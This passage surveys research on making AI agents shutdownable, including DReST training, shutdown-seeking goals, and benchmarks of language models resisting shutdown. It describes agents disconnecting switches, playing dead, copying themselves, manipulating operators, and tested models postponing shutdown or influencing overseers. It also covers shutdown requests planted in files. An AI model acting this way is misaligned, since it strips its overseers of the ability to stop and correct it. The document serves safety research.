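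Neutrality gives the agent no reason to protect the switch. If changing the probabilities raised the speech's scores to 5 and 10, a neutral agent would do so, which would postpone its shutdown. It would also cut a cable that carried the stop signal if that let it work faster.

A neutral agent might also build other agents. A commenter on *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone does not guarantee that it won't, because the agent will create helpers if they are useful enough for each possible trajectory length. The commenter expects less trouble than this suggests, because the easiest helper to make is a copy, which would also be neutral, and because the agent would not give anything up to hide its helpers from people. But an operator who switches off the original still has to find and switch off the copies.

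### A reward for choosing at random

An ordinary reward usually favours one length, so training an agent to satisfy POST requires a different one. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST, on simple agents in a gridworld. The agent goes through a series of short episodes in environments that look identical to it, and it can't remember which lengths it chose before. In episode i, collecting a coin of value c earns

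λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier episodes in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. If the agent had divided its choices equally, it would have chosen that length (i − 1)/k times. The reward is lower if it has chosen the length more often than this, and higher if less often. The number m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run earn the same before the adjustment for earlier choices.

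Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run in all four episodes so far. In the fifth, a perfect long run earns 0.9² = 0.81, and a perfect short run earns 0.9⁻² = 1.23. The agent would switch to the short run if it remembered its earlier choices. Since it can't, it does best by choosing each length half the time. Over 32 perfect episodes, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 15.9 in total, and one that chooses at random earns about 32.7 on average.

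### Tests on gridworlds and language models

Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in grids of up to five by five cells. Each run ends after a set number of steps, but the grid contains a button that delays the end. They trained the agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new designs. They trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. They compared DReST with a default reward equal to the value of the coins.

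Their neutrality score measures how evenly an agent divides its choices between lengths, using the formula

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one. Their usefulness score is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

| Agent | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
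|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues had not expected the DReST agents to be more useful. The default agents did better on the training grids, and the researchers suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely. The neutrality scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that chose one of two lengths 79% of the time would still score about 0.74.

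They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of such choices. On 1,000 new descriptions, a model trained with the default reward always pressed the delay button and took the more valuable coin. The DReST model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run the other 564 times. The researchers then gave both models 100 prompts in which they could increase their expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The default model did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. There were two options, so a model that had learned only to answer at random would do so about half the time.

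The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* addresses this doubt with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo, where the model chooses between a better and a worse result in a short or a long run. After training, both models chose the best short run and the best long run almost equally often. The researchers then gave them 500 prompts like the one about the mayor's speech, where, unlike in the training prompts, the model can change only the probabilities.

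| Model | Average probability of choosing to postpone shutdown | Share of prompts where postponing was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59.4% |
| Qwen after training | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53.0% |
| Llama after training | 23% | 0.0% |

Both averages ended well below 50%, so the models had learned to do more than answer at random, but a fully neutral model would have scored zero. If Qwen sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would have a 97% chance of postponing shutdown at least once in ten such choices. It would almost never postpone shutdown if it always gave its most likely answer.

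Further tests varied how postponing shutdown affected the model's score. When postponing made no difference to the score for either length, Qwen was close to indifferent, as neutrality predicts, though this would not reassure an operator. When postponing improved the score for each length, Qwen favoured it. Llama was still reluctant to postpone, which was a mistake but is the better result for keeping an AI under control.

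The main tests let the models delay shutdown but not hasten it, so they provide evidence about resisting shutdown but not about provoking it. A trained model might treat the two differently, although the theory treats them alike.

### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents ignore an important consideration, which is how much more they could gain from a longer run. In his example, a run in a gridworld with two coins lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five by pressing a delay button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent that satisfies POST chooses at random between the best two-step run and the best five-step run, so it often stops with fewer coins. Even if the longer run offered a thousand coins, the agent would still choose the shorter run half the time.

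He compares such an agent to someone who argues against paying taxes because you will be richer if you haven't paid, whether or not you end up in jail. That person ignores that paying affects whether you go to jail. The agent likewise does its best for each length but ignores that it can change the length.

The usefulness score does not measure this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same time. Suppose the short run offers 1 coin and the long run offers 1,000. A perfectly neutral agent collects 500.5 coins on average and still gets a usefulness score of 1. The loss can be greater when there are more possible run lengths. If there are ten and only the longest offers many coins, the agent collects about a tenth of what it could.

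Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They avoid it because an agent could do well on it only by preferring longer runs, which might lead it to resist shutdown. They also rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, since they behave much like expected utility maximisers that are certain they can't affect when they stop. They plan to test this claim.

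The argument weakens Thorstad's objection for agents that face uncertain shutdown, because they do not choose run lengths at random. In the speech example, the neutral agent's expected score is 6 instead of 6.5, a modest loss. Operators can often avoid even that loss by extending the run themselves. In Thorstad's gridworld, for example, they could set the length to five steps. His objection remains strong for agents that have to keep themselves running without help. A robot at a remote site that treats a flat battery as shutdown has no reason to interrupt its work to recharge, however much it could do afterwards.

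### Incentives to prevent and to cause a press

The table compares the neutral designs with a shutdown goal, assuming that each works as its designers intended:

| Design | Reason to prevent a press | Reason to cause a press | Reason to keep the switch working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only if presses tend to follow good news | Only if the agent can arrange for presses to follow bad news | None |
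| POST with Neutrality | None if preventing it makes the work worse | None if causing it makes the work worse | None |
| Shutdown goal | None, unless the press brings a slow or unreliable shutdown | Yes, unless the agent has a better route to the off state | Yes, until the agent is off |

Safely interruptible learners, like the neutral designs in the last column, have no reason to keep their shutdown switch working. A shutdown-seeking agent needs a working switch to reach its goal, so it would repair a broken switch that a neutral agent would leave broken. But it also has a reason to get its operator to use the switch.

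Neutral designs give an agent less reason to cause a press than shutdown-seeking designs do. A shutdown-seeking agent gains by provoking its operator whenever that is its quickest or surest way to be switched off, but a utility-indifferent agent gains only if it can link presses to bad news. A neutral agent has no reason to provoke its operator if doing so makes its work worse, as spoiling a job or starting a fight usually would.

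Training errors affect the designs differently. An error in the compensating term gives the agent a reason to cause or prevent shutdown, which a capable agent may find a way to act on. With POST, a model can learn the trained behaviour almost perfectly and still not be fully neutral when it can change only the probabilities of earlier and later shutdown. After training, Qwen still had an average probability of 30% of accepting a lower score to postpone shutdown. The exact strength of a shutdown goal matters less, because an agent will seek shutdown whether it values being off slightly more than anything else or far more. But if training makes the goal stronger than intended, the agent will accept larger losses to get its operator to press the switch.

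## Defining "off" and training an agent to want it

Before designers can train an agent to seek shutdown, they have to decide what counts as being shut down. "Off" could mean that somebody pressed the button, that the machine draws no power or that it produces no more output. The choice hardly matters for a printer, but an agent rewarded for being off might look for ways to meet one of these conditions without the others.

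### What counts as being off

The table lists possible goals and how an agent could meet each without shutting down in the way its designers wanted.

| Goal | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Press the shutdown button | The agent disconnects the button and keeps pressing it |
| Use less than a set amount of computing power | The agent moves its work to machines that nobody measures |
| Be off for a while | The agent sets up defences first, then restarts |
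| Be shut down as often as possible | The agent arranges for someone to keep turning it back on |
| Be off permanently | The agent destroys whatever could restart it |
| Receive no further inputs | The agent cuts its own input lines and carries on acting |

Conitzer asks whether the goal should be to press the button or to be off. An agent that only wants to press the button might find a way to do so without shutting down. It could then gather resources to make sure it had really pressed the button, or press it many times. An agent that only wants to be off might choose a destructive method, such as blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests combining the two into the goal of shutting down by pressing the button. Pressing a disconnected button or setting off a bomb would not satisfy this goal, but the agent could still do harm on its way to the button.

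Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown by computing power because designers may already want agents to monitor their own computing power to plan tasks. The difficulty is deciding which computers count. If the limit applies to one machine, the agent can move to another. If it applies to every machine on which the agent runs, designers have to decide whether a copy is the same agent.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) count a system as shut down only if any subagents are off too. Their model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, because an agent that has created helpers it can't control may try to obey and fail. But Goldstein and Robinson warn that an agent that identifies with all its copies, or even with similar systems, might try to destroy the whole world to make sure they were all off. An agent might also believe that it dies when it splits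 in two, in which case it could meet its goal by copying itself. Designers could count only the copies and helpers that the agent has made, but operators would still have to find them.

An agent that seeks temporary shutdown may want to protect itself while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an agent that sets up cyber defences so that people can't permanently disable it while it is "asleep". It has more reason to do this if it also has a secondary goal to return to, such as making paperclips. They think an agent that seeks permanent shutdown has less reason to entrench itself. But whether shutdown is permanent depends on what people do afterwards, so such an agent has a reason to delete its backups first or frighten people out of ever restarting it. It may also object to its designers' plan to try again with an adjusted version, if it regards that version as itself.

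Goldstein and Robinson add that training might accidentally produce an agent that wants to be shut down as many times as possible. Suppose each shutdown is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent shuts down now and stays off, its total is 1. If somebody restarts it often enough for it to shut down every second step, its total is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. The agent therefore gains by writing a program that restarts it, or by persuading its operators to restart it.

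Defining shutdown as receiving no further inputs works for AIXI, which acts only in response to a percept. But a robot with its cameras unplugged can still drive its motors, and if it has also cut its network cable, it can't receive a command to stop. Defining shutdown as taking no further actions avoids this problem, but still ignores the continuing effects of the agent's earlier actions.

### Shutting down quickly and without harm

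Conitzer asks for an agent to shut down "gracefully and quickly". An agent that delays its shutdown may use the time to make major changes in the world so that its plan or a backup plan is more likely to work. The shutdown also needs to be graceful because some quick methods are destructive.

These two demands can conflict. Suppose an agent can turn itself off in one step by cutting the power to a building, or in five steps by closing its files and pressing the button. If being off is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, cutting the power is worth 0.9 and the careful method is worth 0.59. The designers therefore have to penalize the damage by more than 0.31. A more patient agent would need a smaller penalty, but would also have less reason to hurry.

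Carey and Everitt state a condition for harmless shutdown as part of a broader definition of control. In their model, the agent acts, a human may request shutdown, and the agent then decides how to respond. The human's utility, U, measures how good the outcome is for the human, with 0 as neutral. S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents are off. They call an agent's policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

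- Obedience: a request for shutdown always leads to S = 0.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, meaning that if the agent were shut down, the human's expected utility would not be negative.

The caution condition prevents an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent has taken over a hospital's computer systems and runs them badly, so that letting it continue is worth −5. If nobody else can now run them, shutting it down is worth −50. A vigilant human would leave it on, so the agent would avoid shutdown without ever disobeying.

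Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable policy never has negative expected utility for the human. The human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the agent obeys, so the result is on average at least as good as shutdown. Caution requires shutdown itself to be at least neutral for the human.

An agent that blew up a laboratory to turn itself off would fail the caution test unless it had done enough good to make up for the damage. Because the test uses an average, a policy could pass with a 99% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 1% chance of one worth −90. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already includes any aversion to such risks.

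But a shutdown-seeking agent can meet all three conditions and still manipulate its operator. A human who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant, even if some of the requests are unnecessary. An agent that pesters its operator into switching it off every morning is obedient and ensures vigilance. It is also cautious if its earlier work was worth at least as much as the annoyance. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent might manipulate a human into being vigilant if other good acts outweigh the harm.

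Requiring shutdown to be harmless also brings back some of the difficulty that a shutdown goal was meant to avoid, because designers who test for caution need some measure of what is good for people. A rough measure that covers only the obvious ways turning an agent off could do damage might be enough.

### Rewarding the press

Goldstein and Robinson propose putting a shutdown button in the agent's training environment and giving the agent a large reward every time it presses the button. They recognise that the agent may come to value the button itself. The agent would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could press it without being shut down.

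Suppose an agent values each press of its shutdown button at 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. Pressing a working button is worth 1 in total, because it shuts the agent down and the agent can't press it again. If the agent spends one step disconnecting the button and then presses it forever, it gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that values being off gains nothing by disconnecting the button. But if every button in training works and the agent can't disconnect it, both agents behave identically, and the trainers can't tell which one they have produced.

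Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal deeper into reinforcement learning, perhaps with the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied. If the agent loses reward at every step it is on, pressing a disconnected button doesn't stop the losses. However, Martin and colleagues' result concerns an agent that maximises future reward, which a trained agent might not do. Training may leave it with a habit of pressing buttons, or an aversion to some feature of the training environment that happened to accompany the penalties.

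Trainers could also vary the environment by including disconnected buttons and several kinds of off switch, and reward the agent only when it was really off. An agent that valued pressing buttons would then score worse in training than one that valued shutdown. This would distinguish between the goals the trainers had thought of, but perhaps not others.

Varying the buttons can't show whether the agent wants permanent shutdown. Trainers restart it for the next episode, so an agent that wants to be off for good may behave just like one that wants to be shut down repeatedly. Restarts can also affect what an agent learns. Conitzer cites a study by Yuri Burda and colleagues in which curiosity-driven agents learned to avoid dying in video games. Death only sent them back to the start, but the start had become too familiar to interest them.

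### Rewarding steps towards shutdown

Early in training, an agent that has to get past a barrier may almost never reach the button and receive the reward. Engineers often address this by rewarding progress as well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how even a small reward of this kind can make an agent stop short of its goal.

The paper's main example has three states. The agent earns 0 in a common state, −1 in an intermediate state and a large reward M at the goal, after which it returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε. From the intermediate state, the agent can stay or move to the goal.

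Let ε be 1% and M be 20. An agent that always tries to move on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and earns 0.19 per step on average. Suppose the trainers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of +1 because it leads to the goal. With this reward, moving on earns 0.21 per step on average, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a mistaken reward of 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the goal, is enough to make it stay.

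The paper proves a more general result for this example, assuming that the reward function mixes each state's true reward with its value, which includes the rewards likely to follow. For any fixed degree of mixing, the agent will stay in the intermediate state if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Such mixing can happen without anyone deciding to reward progress. When people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, they may prefer one that ends with the agent close to its goal because they expect it to succeed. If the learner assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, it rewards the agent for being close to the goal. The paper describes an agent trained with a learned reward on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, and completing the level would have ended the game, but the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

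By the same reasoning, an agent whose reward function treats steps towards shutdown as valuable in themselves may stay on to keep collecting that reward. The paper's argument for this is informal, and it includes no theorem or experiment about shutdown itself.

How the trainers reward shutdown affects how easily this could happen. Suppose an agent beside its button gets a reward of s for each step it waits there, and a single reward of 1 for pressing the button. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 10s, so the agent waits if s is more than 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, it waits if s is more than 0.01. A patient agent can therefore give up shutdown for a tiny reward per step. If the trainers instead value being off at r for every step after the press, the agent presses whenever r is greater than s, however patient it is. They can give the agent the total value of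 those steps at the moment of the press, since it will not be running later.

Trainers can also reward progress without changing which policy is best, using a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The trainers give each state a rating. At each step they add the discounted rating of the new state and subtract the rating of the old one. If the discount factor is 0.9, the state beside the button has a rating of 1 and the off state has a rating of 0, each step of waiting earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Waiting forever adds −1 in total, and so does pressing immediately, so the added terms don't affect the choice between them. But the method only helps trainers who know they are rewarding progress. It doesn't remove a reward for progress that the agent has learned from people's choices.

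Rewarding the agent for tasks it completes on the way to shutdown creates a similar risk. If the agent comes to value the tasks themselves, it has the usual reason to stay on and finish them.

### From training to deployment

Even if training succeeds, the agent will later work in conditions that differ from those in training. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* examines how large the difference can be before an agent that shuts down in one setting fails to do so in another. It represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. Designers choose which states count, and might include only those in which the agent turned itself off within five minutes of deployment, or without creating any remote subagents. The set could also include states in which the agent has handed control to people for the rest of the run.

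One theorem covers agents that earn close to the highest possible reward. A policy is ε-optimal if, from every state, its value is less than ε below the best possible. A setting is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average. Under the theorem, if the training setting is (N, ε)-safe, every sufficiently similar setting is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that no state outside the safe set is too similar to one inside it. For example, if every policy within 1 of the best shuts down within 10 steps on average in training, every policy within 0.5 of the best shuts down within 11 steps on average in a sufficiently similar deployment setting.

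Two states are similar here if each action earns about the same reward in both and leads to similar states. Two settings are similar if every state in each has a close match in the other.

The condition about similar states excludes what the paper calls "playing dead". Suppose a standby mode looks almost exactly like the off state but gives the agent a tiny chance of waking up at each step. If every route to the off state is changed to lead to standby instead, the setting has hardly changed by this measure. Yet the paper proves that in its example, no nearly optimal policy then ever reaches a safe state. The agent behaves as it did in training, enters standby, stays there for a long time and then becomes active again. Real machines often have standby modes, so designers can't assume this condition holds.

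Another result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model whose developers have finished training it. The states include the model's internal representations of its inputs, and the actions are the pieces of text it can produce. The theorem limits how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the setting changes. For sufficiently small changes, the fall per unit of change is less than

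(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of safe states,

where λ is close to 1 if the agent tends to take a long time to shut down.

Suppose there is one safe state and the agent has a 10% chance of shutting down at each step, so λ = 0.9. The limit is then 10 × 11 = 110, so a change of 0.0001 lowers the probability of shutdown by at most about one percentage point. If the chance is 1% per step, the limit is 100 × 101 = 10,100, and the same change could in principle reduce the probability from 1 to 0. A barrier that keeps a shutdown-seeking agent working longer therefore weakens this guarantee.

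The paper warns that the changes its theorems allow may be too small to be useful. The size of a change also depends on the total number of states, which is enormous for a language model. And a more capable model will be better at distinguishing tests from real use, so its internal representations of the two will be further apart even if the inputs seem similar to people.

Both theorems start from an agent that already shuts down in the first setting, and they do not show that training gave it the right goal. An agent also counts as safe under them if it resists shutdown at first, or improperly influences the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. Designers can exclude harmful shutdowns by counting only harmless ones as safe, but they would then need to define harmlessness, as Carey and Everitt do.

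### Tests on language models

Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), in which some models got round a shutdown script to finish their task. They report that resistance depended on both the wording and the position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

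Thorstad reports that Grok 4, the model that resisted most persistently, still resisted in 67% of runs when told clearly to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Resistance fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated the same set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated explicitly that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared when they told models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with a strong drive to survive might have resisted more after hearing that. But these results only show that a clear instruction outweighed the model's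 reasons to continue. They don't show how strong those reasons were or how the model would behave without such an instruction.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. It tests seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (conversations between real developers and coding agents). It uses six requests at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in all. The requests include a plain instruction to stop, a warning about a production failure and a notice that the task has been cancelled. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator.

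Models failed to comply in 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests, 1.4% of the SWE-chat tests and 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests. In an earlier experiment without a trusted operator or signatures, they failed to comply much more often. The researchers also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. In those tests, stopping was the mistake. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

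| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without signature check | Stopped after a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

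Some of the apparent resistance was reasonable caution about who had sent the request. In 38.6% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious, although few of the models that did so checked the signature. But on SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, so doubts about the sender do not explain every case. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi verified the request but postponed shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. After a warning that its text budget was nearly used up, it wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly.

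Asking models whether they refuse would miss much of this non-compliance. On SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, most non-compliant models just issued another command, but on SWE-chat, about 70% of non-compliant responses explicitly postponed or refused shutdown.

Biyani and colleagues also used two other language models to judge whether the transcripts came from tests. With the shutdown exchange included, the SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, where 1 means certainly a test. Transcripts from real use had a similar score of 0.81. The other two collections scored about 0.95 and 0.98, so models may have behaved well there partly because they recognised a test.

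These tests define shutdown narrowly. A model passes if it replies with the command to terminate, and Biyani and colleagues note that this does not show that a running process would stop for good. They also tested only software work and goals given in the prompt. A model might behave differently when pursuing a goal it acquired in training.

### What a test of a shutdown goal would need

None of these experiments gives a model the goal of being shut down. Goldstein and Robinson propose such training and Conitzer analyses the idea, but neither paper reports an experiment. The tests on language models and the off-switch gridworld both give the agent a task that shutdown would interrupt. Resistance in these tests shows that a task can give an agent a reason to stay on, but it is not evidence about whether an agent that wants to be off would do honest work or provoke its operator.

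A shutdown-seeking agent might get a perfect score in *ShutdownMod*'s main tests, because it would have every reason to accept each request. It would also have a reason to accept requests planted in its files, so anyone who could add text to those files could stop its work. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would count as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown. The same would be true if it manipulated its operator into making a request. The researchers suggest that future tests let agents influence whether and when a request arrives.

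To test a shutdown goal, researchers could give a model a job, place a barrier between it and its off switch, and add a simulated operator who can switch it off. They would record whether the model did the job, asked openly for shutdown, deceived the operator or caused damage, and compare the results with those of the same model without the shutdown goal. Unlike Cullen and colleagues' main tests, this experiment would have to let the model hasten its shutdown.

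Researchers could quickly state the goal in a prompt, but Conitzer notes that a prompt is only one of the things that shape a language model's output, and earlier training to finish tasks might outweigh it. If the model behaved well, the researchers would not know whether the goal was safe or the model had barely adopted it. They could check by giving the model an easy, harmless way to turn itself off and seeing whether it did. If they trained the goal into the model instead, they would also need to include disconnected buttons and temporary shutdowns to find out which kind of "off" it had learned to seek.
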